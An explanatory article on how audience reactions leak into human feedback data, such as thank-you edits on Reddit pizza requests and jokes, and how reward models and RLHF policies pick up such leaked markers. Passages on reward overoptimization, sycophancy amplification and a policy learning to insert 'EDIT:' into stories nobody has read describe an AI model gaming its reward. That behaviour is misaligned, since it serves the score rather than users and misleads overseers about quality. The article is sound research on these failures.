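# How audience reactions leak into the text of human feedback data

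## What human feedback data is and how a verdict enters the text

Human feedback data pairs texts with a record of what people thought of them, such as how many votes a forum post got or which of two chatbot replies a paid rater preferred. Developers train language models on these pairs to predict human approval or to write text that people will approve of. The stored text is meant to be the text people judged, but it is often a later version that someone changed after the first reactions came in, and the changes can reveal the judgment.

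Requests for free pizza supply about the plainest example. On Random Acts of Pizza, a community on the discussion site Reddit, people explain why they could do with a pizza, and now and then a stranger sends one. Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014), in *Pizza Request Dataset*, published 5,671 of these requests, each with a label for whether the pizza came. Some requesters had gone back to their post afterwards and added a line, of which the documentation gives a specimen: "EDIT: Thanks /u/foo, the pizza was delicous". A model whose job is to predict success from the text only has to find that line. Wherever the line appears the model will be right, and it will have learned nothing about how to ask for a pizza. (The three researchers saw the trouble, and supplied a second copy of each text with such lines taken out.)

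### Verdicts, reward models and policies

The label in the pizza data is a *verdict*, a recorded human judgment used as a training label. Developers of language models use verdicts mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better answer. They then use these pairs to train a *reward model*, usually a language model modified to give a text a single score. A second model, the *policy*, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score high. The reward model stands in for human approval because it would cost too much to have a person read everything the policy writes during training.

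The usual way to train a reward model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Anything in the text that helps distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones therefore tends to affect the score. The formula has no term for when or why a sentence entered the text.

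Some verdicts are *elicited*, meaning that a developer asks people to rate an answer or choose between two. Others are *found*, meaning that a researcher collects votes or accepted answers that people had already given for their own reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, holds 385,000 found verdicts from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each verdict compares two comments under the same post. The higher-scoring comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The documentation contrasts this dataset with HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, in which individual people compared machine-written replies in a live chat.

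The difference between elicited verdicts and forum votes matters because it affects how long a text stays open to change. When a rater compares two fixed replies and moves on, there is little time for anyone to alter either. Forum votes can arrive over months, while the author is still free to edit the page. But some elicited verdicts also come after the text has had time to change. A chat user may rate an answer after sending several more messages or asking for another try, and the record the company stores may include those later exchanges.

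### The order of events

In outline, the life of a feedback record runs like this:

1. Someone writes the text. Until anyone responds, it is the *pre-reaction text*.
2. An *early reaction* reaches the author or user: first votes, a reply, a complaint.
3. Because of that reaction, the text changes.
4. The verdict becomes final.
5. A researcher or company collects the text and the verdict together.

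The collector normally takes the text as it stands at step 5. Althoff and colleagues retrieved their dataset of pizza requests on September 30, 2013, and the oldest request dated from December 2010. The first requesters therefore had nearly three years to edit their text, and the last had about a day.

An early reaction helps predict the final verdict. The first twenty votes on a post are part of the final count, and the people who vote later probably have similar tastes. An author who thanks readers for those twenty votes is therefore revealing part of the result. The pizza request is an extreme case because the stranger's gift is the reaction and also settles the verdict, so steps 3 and 4 happen in reverse order.

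*Reaction contamination* is material that is in a stored text only because of an early reaction. The literature has no settled name for it. It gets in by three routes, and a different party writes the added text in each. With *edits*, whoever wrote the judged text adds to it or rewrites it, as the pizza requesters did. With *follow-ups*, the chat user writes the new text. A user might reply to a chatbot's answer with "no, I asked for metric units", and if that message goes to the reward model along with the answer, the input contains an explicit complaint. With *regenerations*, the model writes the new text. The user asks for another try, and the stored text is a second answer to the same prompt, which would not exist if the first had pleased the user and may even open with an apology.

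### Label leakage

People who build models to predict sales or disease encountered this kind of problem long before RLHF, and they call it *leakage*. Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as introducing information about the target (what the model is meant to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends largely on time. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) restates the definition in terms of what would legitimately be available at prediction time, which means an input may contain only what the model's user will have when the prediction is due. *Label leakage* occurs when an input breaks this rule by carrying information about the label that would be missing when the model is in use.

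A medical case is similar to the pizza one. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions were based partly on a doctor's reaction to the patient.

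Claudia Perlich, one of the researchers behind the 2012 definition, gave a stranger example in a podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers at Amazon wanted to find customers who might buy jewelry, and their model picked out people who had spent nothing in any other category. Everyone in Amazon's customer records had bought something, so a customer who had bought nothing else must have bought jewelry. Perlich's remedy is to use time stamps, building the input from what each customer had bought up to some date and predicting what they buy after it. This is impossible if the records contain only one total per category, without dates.

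*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from the logs of their course software, puts the same idea exactly. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ be all the records about student $i$, and $\tau(r)$ the time of record $r$. With an *observation cutoff* at time $t$, the input must depend on nothing except

$$\mathcal{R}_i^{(\le t)} = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R}_i : \tau(r) \le t \,\}$$

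The filter also has to come before records are merged, since later information can otherwise survive in the merged result. An edited forum post is one such result. Its current text combines the original with all later edits, so a collector who has only that text may be unable to tell a sentence written on the first day from one the author added on the third.

For a reward model, the cutoff is unusually early. The policy has just finished an answer and nobody has read it, so nobody can have voted on it or complained about it. Anything in the training text that depends on a reader's reaction therefore comes from after the cutoff.

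Wording alone does not show which sentences those are. In *How to Ask for a Favor* (2014), the paper that accompanies the pizza data, Althoff and colleagues set out to use only information available when a request was posted, and even recalculated each requester's Reddit reputation as of that moment. In the paper's regression, requests that expressed gratitude still had about 30% higher odds of success than otherwise similar requests. "Thanks in advance" is therefore a legitimate clue, while thanks for a pizza already eaten is a leak. If the cleaning missed some of the later thanks, part of that 30% is leakage. Predicting success from that information alone was hard. About a quarter of the requests succeeded, and the best model ranked a successful request above an unsuccessful one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

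Whether a phrase counts as leakage depends on the model's purpose as well as on timing. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, defines leakage relative to the prediction time, the population and the intended use. Someone who wants to find popular posts in an old archive could properly search for authors thanking their readers, but the same phrase is a leak in a reward model that has to score new answers.

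Leakage is hard to catch because developers normally test a model on data they held back from training, and, as Perlich points out in the interview, that data went through the same preparation and has the same flaw. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, describes the typical outcome as excellent results offline and silent failure in production. In RLHF, the policy can also learn to put the leaked phrases in, because it writes the text that the reward model scores. The sepsis model did not face this problem, since a patient cannot write the prescription.

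### Herding, noise and test questions

Herding, in which voters copy one another, is easy to confuse with reaction contamination because both begin with early votes. According to the documentation of the Stanford dataset, Reddit scores are public and a high score makes further positive votes more likely. This distorts the verdict but doesn't change the text, so freezing every post at the moment of publication would not reduce herding. Hiding the running score from voters would not prevent reaction contamination, because authors who could still see the score would go on adding their thanks.

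Plain label noise is a different problem. Raters get tired, disagree with each other and click the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this because, as Lambert explains, it treats recorded preferences as a noisy reflection of the underlying strength of the two answers. If the slips are unrelated to what the texts contain, they make the scores less precise, and a larger dataset mostly averages them out. A thank-you line, by contrast, appears with one verdict and hardly ever with the other, so a model trained on more data of the same kind learns the association more firmly.

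The word "contamination" can also cause confusion because, in work on language models, it more often refers to test questions that appear in the training data, so that a good score may reflect memory. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts leakage into eight types and treats this problem separately from inputs that reveal the outcome. It classes examples that appear in both the training and test sets as a failure to separate the sets, and an input that is a proxy for the outcome as a feature that is "not legitimate". Thank-you lines in a feedback dataset are proxies of this kind, and they would remain in both sets even if a developer removed every duplicate.

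Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide the illegitimate features, because they hold that deciding what is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular task. Their examples come from scientific research. The published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294 affected papers across 17 fields. The 2022 version lists fields ranging from genomics to computer security, but not feedback data for language models. The general idea applies to feedback data too, but the counts do not show how common the problem is there.

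### Edits that announce and edits that improve

In an *announcing edit*, the writer reports or answers the audience's reaction without changing the substance of the text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives an example from r/Jokes, Reddit's forum for jokes. Before using upvotes as a signal of preference, the researchers deleted phrases such as "thanks for the gold" (gold is an award that one Reddit user gives another) because these phrases appear only on posts that are already popular. Such a line doesn't affect how funny the joke is, so a reward model that scores a joke higher for including it has learned something false about jokes.

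An *improving edit* changes the substance. Suppose a programmer answers a question with code, a commenter points out that it crashes on an empty list, and the programmer adds the missing check. The answer is now better, and a reward model ought to score it higher. The check is reaction contamination by the definition above, since the programmer added it only because somebody commented. It is much less clearly label leakage, because a policy could have included the check in its first draft without a comment.

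The problem here is more a mismatch between votes and text than leakage. People who voted before the fix were judging code that crashed, but their votes are now attached to code that works. There may also be some less obvious leakage. Popular answers draw more comments and so, presumably, more corrections. Part of the link between careful code and high scores could therefore exist because high scores lead to more careful code.

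Many edits both improve the text and record a reader's reaction to it. A programmer might repair the code and add underneath, "EDIT: now handles empty lists, thanks to the commenter below". A researcher can delete that note and keep the repair. But if the programmer leaves the old code in place and puts the corrected version after "EDIT:", a rule that cuts everything from the marker onward will delete the correction and leave only the code that crashes.

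## What a leaked verdict does to a reward model, in numbers

Let $X_0$ be the text before any reaction, $R$ the early reaction, $X_1$ the text in the dataset, and $Y$ the verdict. The reward model trains on $X_1$ and $Y$, but the new policy answers it later scores are pre-reaction texts, like $X_0$.

### How much the stored text adds

Information theory has a measure for what the stored text reveals about the verdict beyond what the original already revealed. It is the conditional mutual information

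$$I(X_1;Y \mid X_0) = H(Y \mid X_0) - H(Y \mid X_0, X_1)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the verdict in bits. The first term is the uncertainty left to someone who has read the original, and the second is the uncertainty left to someone who has read both versions. The difference can't be negative. It is zero if authors change their posts in ways unrelated to how the vote turns out, and positive if some of them thank readers for their votes.

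A positive value means that the stored text carries information about the verdict that the original lacked, but this is not necessarily a harmful leak. An edit that improves the text, such as the programmer's fix for empty lists, also makes the value positive if later voters approve of it. The difference is that the fix caused some of the votes, whereas the thank-you and the final count both result from the same early votes.

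In principle, a dataset that also recorded $R$ would allow a finer test. The quantity $I(X_1;Y \mid X_0, R)$ measures how much the stored text adds to what $X_0$ and the early reaction already tell us about $Y$. It is zero when the edit is a pure thank-you, but a repair that won over later voters still adds something, provided that some authors who got the same comment didn't make the repair. The difference would be less clear in real data, because many edits both thank and repair, and no log records every reaction. A collector who has only the final text can calculate neither quantity.

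### One marker in 96,080 stories

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* provides the counts for a worked example. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction; 48,040 have a score of at least 10 and 48,040 have a lower one. The paper reports 1,439 edit markers (visible signs of a later change, such as "EDIT:") among the high-scoring stories and 866 among the low-scoring ones. The researchers attribute the imbalance to writers editing popular posts more, and list it as a problem they did not fix.

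If no story has more than one marker, 3.0% of high-scoring stories have one, against 1.8% of low-scoring stories. The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.66. Finding a marker therefore raises the odds that a story belongs to the high-scoring half from even to 1.66 to 1, or a probability of 62%. The natural logarithm of 1.66, which is 0.51, is convenient for reward models because in the Bradley-Terry formula a lead of $b$ points multiplies the odds of winning by $e^b$. A model that scored stories by their log-odds of popularity, using only the marker, would give it a bonus of about half a point.

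As a classifier the marker is nearly useless. The usual yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counting half and 0.5 meaning guesswork. For a clue that is either there or not, it works out as

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.030 - 0.018}{2} = 0.506$$

(The same formula fits an artificial case from the paper. The researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the mark alone reached an AUC of 0.70.)

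The paper's full model, a language model trained on the stories and their labels, had an AUC of 0.792. If the rest of the model's log-odds are roughly normally distributed, and unrelated to the marker within each half, adding the marker raises the AUC by about 0.0005. With 7,008 test stories, the standard error is around 0.005, ten times as large, so comparing test scores before and after deleting the markers would not reveal a difference.

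The AUC depends on the difference between the two rates, while the bonus depends on their ratio, so rare markers can be harder to notice and more heavily rewarded. If a phrase such as thanks for an award appeared in 0.3% of popular posts and 0.03% of unpopular ones, its AUC would be only 0.501, but its bonus would be 2.3 points, more than four times that of the edit marker.

The 0.51 is only an estimate of what a reward model would learn. Good stories attract readers, and readers prompt edits, so some of the marker's evidence is already in the prose. A model that judged prose well would learn a smaller bonus for the marker, based only on what it adds once $X_0$ is known. The counts also don't distinguish between edits that announce a reaction, edits that improve the story, and typo fixes the author made unprompted.

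### Paired comparisons

Reward models usually train on pairs, and a marker affects a pair only when just one of the two texts contains it. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. If both texts contain the marker, the bonus for it cancels. Pairing high-scoring stories with low-scoring ones at random would give roughly the following numbers.

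| Which story has the marker | Pairs per 100,000 | Effect on the marker's bonus |
|---|---:|---|
| Neither | 95,256 | None |
| High-scoring story only | 2,941 | Raises it |
| Low-scoring story only | 1,749 | Lowers it |
| Both | 54 | None |

The marked story wins 2,941 of the 4,690 relevant pairs, or 62.7%. The score gap that best fits these results is $\ln(2941/1749) = 0.52$. This is slightly above 0.51 because the lack of a marker is also weak evidence of a low score.

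Real training data has comparable imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes the same kind of table for 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which developers use to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list format, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

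Bharadwaj and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite answers so that they had more of one feature but otherwise stayed much the same. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored the results, and people judged them too. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases, although the tilt in the training data was slight. On lists, they disagreed in only about 15%, since people liked the lists too. Across the five features in the study, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human one. The study did not train matching reward models with and without the imbalance, so we can't tell how much of the gap the imbalance caused. But a small additive bonus for a feature would behave much like this, because it would decide nearly all pairs that are otherwise equal but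 very few ordinary pairs, where the texts differ in many other ways.

More data of the same kind won't shrink the bonus. With 48,040 stories in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 runs from about 0.43 to 0.61, and a larger collection would only narrow it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a general version of this problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The paper divides the features of a text into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. Even with unlimited data, training can give weight to a spurious feature, either because winners have more of it on average, as with the 3.0% and 1.8% here, or because it is correlated with a core feature, as it would be if better stories drew more edits. *Style-Debiased DPO* adds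 that training picks up the difference in averages from the first step. (Moya and colleagues call the correlation with a core feature "leakage", which is not the label leakage of the data-mining literature.) A leaked verdict is in one way worse than the case they analyze, because the marker does help predict the recorded votes, so a model that uses it is correct by the standard of its training data.

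The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good texts that differ only in the spurious feature, and to pick each winner at random. In the example, adding 4,690 ties would double the number of pairs in which only one story is marked and lower the marked story's share of wins to 56.4%. This would halve the bonus to 0.26.

### From a half-point bonus to a habit

A bonus of half a point matters little while the reward model only ranks existing stories. It matters much more when a policy trains against the score. Developers normally restrain that training with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy before training. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

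$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward and $\lambda$ a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study flattery and false agreement:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

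Now take two versions of one story, identical except that the second has a marker and therefore scores $b$ points more. In the solution, the odds of the marked version against the unmarked one are $e^{b/\lambda}$ times what they were. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the same factor for a different distortion, the passing moods and fatigue of the people who rate. If the bonus is the same for every story, and marked stories are otherwise no better or worse than unmarked ones, the factor applies to the marker's overall frequency. A marker that begins in a share $p$ of outputs ends in a share $q$, where

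$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{b/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model writes an edit marker in one story per thousand, and let $b = 0.51$.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Factor on the odds | Stories with a marker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 164 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 26,900 | 96% |

The jump between the last two rows occurs because the KL penalty falls below the bonus. Going from a marker in one story per thousand to a marker in every story adds $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ units of KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.1 this means a penalty of 0.69, which is more than the bonus, so the policy adds the marker only some of the time. At 0.05 the penalty is 0.35, which is less than the bonus, so adding the marker to every story is a net gain. The figures are also sensitive to the size of the bonus. Its confidence interval, 0.43 to 0.61, puts the 14% at a coefficient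 of 0.1 anywhere between 7% and 30%. The ties that halve the bonus would cut the 14% to 1.3%, which favors the developer.

Coefficients of this size are common. The training library ms-swift defaults to 0.05 for PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and to 0.1 for DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes an example with 0.001, taken from the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling both the coefficient and every reward leaves the solution unchanged. The table applies to rewards in log-odds, and a developer who rescales rewards before training has to rescale the 0.51 as well. The effects of repeated training rounds also add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds, each using the previous round's policy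 as its reference, have the same ideal solution as one round with the coefficient divided by $k$.

The calculation assumes that the reward is the classifier's log-odds, that the marker adds the same amount to every text, that nothing else about the text changes with it, and that training reaches the optimum. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, a reward model trained on many sources may have learned that "EDIT:" is a good sign in forum fiction but a strange one in an assistant's answer. Shapira and colleagues give the exact expression for a bonus that varies, in which the change in frequency depends on the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among texts with the feature compared with texts without it. A few marked texts with very high rewards can therefore dominate the result. Training also works from samples, so if the reference model wrote a marker once in a million stories, the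 policy might never produce one to be rewarded for. However, a policy that had first learned to imitate these same Reddit stories would start at about 2.4%, the share in the dataset, and end near 80% at a coefficient of 0.1.

A developer can also use a reward model without training against it, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-$N$). This method can favor a marker only if at least one of the answers contains it. If one story in a thousand contains the marker, it can affect the choice less than 10% of the time when $N$ is 100.

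No published experiment appears to have tested the formula on edit markers. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect for agreement with users' mistakes. They used prompts in which a user states something false, and had reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the claim that the sign of the reward gap determines which way the policy drifts, but it does not test the predicted exponential size of the drift.

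A case from a commercial product comes closer to a single rewarded phrase. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem. Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. Some of this difference came from the style's instructions, which asked for playful language. The habit also spread to answers without those instructions, where the reward had never applied. It did not come from reader reactions, and OpenAI does not give the size of the bonus or the coefficient. Still, the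 company's own reward turned a harmless word into a habit across several model releases before anyone found the cause.

### Reward overoptimization

Researchers know the broader problem as reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models trained on those labels. As a policy optimized a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

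$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy, and $\beta$ governs how soon the decline sets in. The KL penalty turned out to act like stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy the gold score was about the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold model and the proxies received the same text, and nobody edited an answer between labeling and training. The measured decline therefore came from proxies that were too small or had been trained on too few comparisons, and more data reduced it. An experimenter would have to add a leaked verdict to such a setup on purpose, and it would do a different kind of damage. Under the assumptions of the marker calculation, the policy improves its stories as much as it would without the marker, but it also adds an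 "EDIT:" to a story that nobody has read.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. A budget well below $\log M$ wastes some of the data, and one well above it risks overoptimization. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

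The rule also helps to judge how alarming the marker table is. In the simplified model behind the rule, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a budget of $K$ gives a coefficient of $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 12.6 (counting every comparison as relevant to every prompt). If $\sigma$ is one point, the coefficient is 0.2, and a developer who kept to the rule would see the marker in only 1.3% of stories. If the policy's stories are more alike and $\sigma$ is half a point, the coefficient is 0.1 and the marker appears in 14% of stories.

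Following the rule with more data makes the leak slightly worse. Aouad and colleagues allow only for noise unrelated to the answers' wording, so in their model the policy can safely move further as comparisons accumulate. But the marker's bonus stays the same size. With $\sigma$ at one point, ten thousand times as many comparisons would raise the recommended budget to about 22 and the share of marked stories from 1.3% to 2.8%.

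## Edits that forum authors make after votes and replies

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, authors often change a post after people have responded to it. *SOTorrent* (Baltes, Dumani and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the histories of 38.4 million questions and answers from the site's record of every version of each post. People had edited 36.1% of these posts at least once, and 87.4% of the edits were by the post's own author. Of the first edits, 80.6% came on the day the post went up, but 9.7% came more than a year later.

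Comments cluster tightly around these edits. Baltes and colleagues examined comments written on the same day as an edit and closer in time to the edit than to the post's creation. Of these, 47.9% came before the edit and 52.1% after it, with a median gap of 18 minutes in either direction. Timing alone doesn't show whether readers prompted the edits or responded to them, so the researchers also read 50 posts in which a comment and an edit were at most ten minutes apart. The two were clearly related in 34 of them. When the comment came first, it was often a clarifying question (14 of 25 posts). In one typical case, a user posted an answer and edited it three times within 35 minutes, while the asker left three comments.

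*The Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* (2018), a longer study of the same data, adds a sample of 20 threads. In four of them, a comment had triggered an edit, and in two, someone had copied text or code between a comment and the post. A reader's words can therefore end up under the author's name.

Edits to Stack Overflow posts are more closely related to comments than to votes. Across all the posts in SOTorrent, the number of versions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the number of comments but only 0.09 with the score (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Comments and score had a correlation of 0.08. Knowing that someone edited a post therefore reveals little about how well it did. An edit can reveal much more when the author mentions the outcome in the text.

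### Authors who report the outcome

The pizza requests on Reddit are still the clearest case. Althoff and colleagues store the full text of each request as `request_text` and a copy cleaned with deletion rules as `request_text_edit_aware`. A third field, `post_was_edited`, records whether Reddit had marked the post as edited.

The rules target only news of success. A requester who came back to add "still hungry, please help" also revealed the outcome so far, but a rule that matches thanks would leave that line in. A researcher can use the third field to exclude every edited request. That field would be a poor input for a model, though, because people who got a pizza have an extra reason to return and edit their post. No field contains the request as first posted.

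The outcome also appears in the data outside the text. Forum users get one badge next to their name if they have received a pizza and a different one if they have since given one. The dataset lists 1,306 requesters with the first badge and 83 with the second. The total of 1,389 is close to the number of successful requests, which is about 1,395 based on the 24.6% success rate given on the *Web data* page of SNAP, the Stanford group that hosts a copy of the dataset. A model given the badge as an input could therefore predict success almost without the text of the request. Althoff and colleagues recorded many of a requester's other details both at the time of the request and at the time of collection, but they recorded the badge only once.

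Popular jokes on Reddit win awards, and their authors edit the posts to say thank you. In the r/Jokes data from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a joke counts as a success if its score was in the top quarter among jokes of similar length, format and topic, and as a failure if it was in the bottom quarter. The researchers discarded the middle half. They also removed thanks for gold, "EDIT:", "Update:", "TL;DR" and Reddit's sarcasm tag from the text, because they considered these to be signs found only on posts that are already popular.

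Writers also edit stories that few people liked. In the same researchers' r/WritingPrompts stories, 38% of the edit markers are in the low-scoring half, so it is too strong to say that edits appear only in popular posts, although thanks for an award may well. How much text a rule removes also matters. If it deletes only "EDIT:", a joke that used to end "EDIT: wow, front page!" now ends "wow, front page!", which still reveals to the model that the joke was popular.

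The way the researchers handled reposts made it more important to strip out edits carefully. When the same joke appeared several times, they kept the longest version, because reposts tend to drop the body of the joke, and gave it the average score of all the versions. But the longest version is presumably also the most likely to include something its author added later.

### Authors who concede

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind replies to the successful argument with the symbol Δ, called a delta. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected 20,626 of these discussions. They tried to predict which of two similar counterarguments had won a delta. In a separate task, they tried to predict from the opening post alone whether the poster would change their mind. A line such as "EDIT: thanks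 for the delta" in a counterargument would reveal the answer to the first task, as would "EDIT: you've convinced me" in an opening post for the second.

The researchers removed explicit edits from posts and comments. They also excluded the poster's delta-awarding reply, and the bot message confirming it, from the conversations they analyzed. The results suggest that few traces of the outcome remained in the text. Their AUC for predicting persuasion from the opening posts was just 0.54, and people who tried a version of the task in a pilot study did no better than chance. If one in ten persuaded posters had left a recognizable concession, and no other posters had, those concessions alone would have produced an AUC of 0.55.

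Researchers still use this corpus. *I understand your perspective* (2026) starts from all 20,626 posts and 1.26 million comments. It describes filters for deleted, missing and very short texts, but none for edits. A concession left in an edited post does less harm there than it would in a reward model's training data, because the study analyzes the discussions rather than training a model on them.

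Edits can also reveal the verdict on posts in r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with codes such as YTA ("You're the asshole") or NTA ("Not the asshole"). According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), a bot finds the highest-scored comment 18 hours after the post and attaches its code to the post as the verdict. The poster can read the comments during those 18 hours, and an addition such as "EDIT: okay, I get it, I've apologized" more or less gives the model the label.

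The cutoff for a post's text has to be the moment of posting, even when the exact time of the official verdict is known. A copy from hour 17, shortly before the verdict, would contain no responses to it, but the author could already have added a concession to the comment that was about to decide it.

Dataset builders have dealt with these edits in different ways:

- *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) eliminates edits and updates from the posts. It also drops posts whose official verdict differs from the top two comments.
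- *The blame game* (2023) uses the 18-hour verdict as its label for 32,696 posts. It describes removing posts that were deleted or too short, partly so that the live site and the archive it draws on would agree.
- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which tests language models on 2,939 posts from early 2025, lists filters for deleted, removed and short posts and for posts about the forum itself. Edits are not on the list.
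- *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) erases the codes from some 600,000 comments so that they don't give the verdict away.

If a poster adds "EDIT: fine, YTA" ("you're the asshole") to the post itself, erasing verdict codes from the comments would not remove it. That line would be a strong clue to the verdict, because about three-quarters of the posts in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* were judged in the poster's favor. It is unclear how often posters concede this way, so it is hard to say how much it matters whether codes are erased from posts as well as comments.

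### Markers left in the data

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the answers from Mathematics Stack Exchange, a sister site of Stack Overflow, still contain edit markers, as do the r/WritingPrompts stories. An answer counts as good if the asker accepted it and it scored at least 3, and as bad if it scored 0 or less. In a model based on word frequencies, "added" had a weight of +2.02 toward a good answer, "edit" had +1.89 and "my comment" had +1.65. The researchers identify these as edit markers that appear after the votes, and did not strip them from the released file.

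It is tempting to read +1.89 as the effect of the word's presence. Since $e^{1.89}$ is 6.6, an answer with "edit" in it would then have 6.6 times the odds of being good. But the model is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values (term frequency-inverse document frequency), and it calculates

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, $w_j$ is the weight of word $j$, and $x_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the answer. That value rises with the number of times the word occurs in the answer and falls with the number of answers that contain it. Software normally rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1 in each answer. In an answer with 100 different terms of about equal importance, each term therefore has a value of 0.1. A single "edit" then adds 0.19 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. If "edit" is twice as important as the other terms, the factor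 is about 1.45. The same word counts for more in a short answer than in a long one.

The model splits weight among words that tend to occur together, as "edit" and "added" might, and such models usually shrink all weights toward zero to avoid overfitting. The +1.89 is therefore not comparable with the 0.51 for the story marker, which came from simple counts of presence and absence. "Added" is also an ordinary word in mathematics, as in "added 3 to both sides", so it doesn't always indicate an edit.

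Part of the weight may reflect the answer's age. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67.3% of the time. An older answer has had longer to collect votes, and its author has had longer to add to it. The researchers balanced the data by date in three-year blocks, which are too coarse to distinguish between two answers posted on the same afternoon.

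The researchers' main safeguard does not control for edit markers. They were concerned that a model could predict the label from the question, so they balanced the data until a question-only model did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.469. A word model given only the answers still had an AUC of 0.621. They treat the difference, 0.152, as support for claims about answer quality. But forum authors put their edit markers in the answers, so the difference includes any contribution from the markers.

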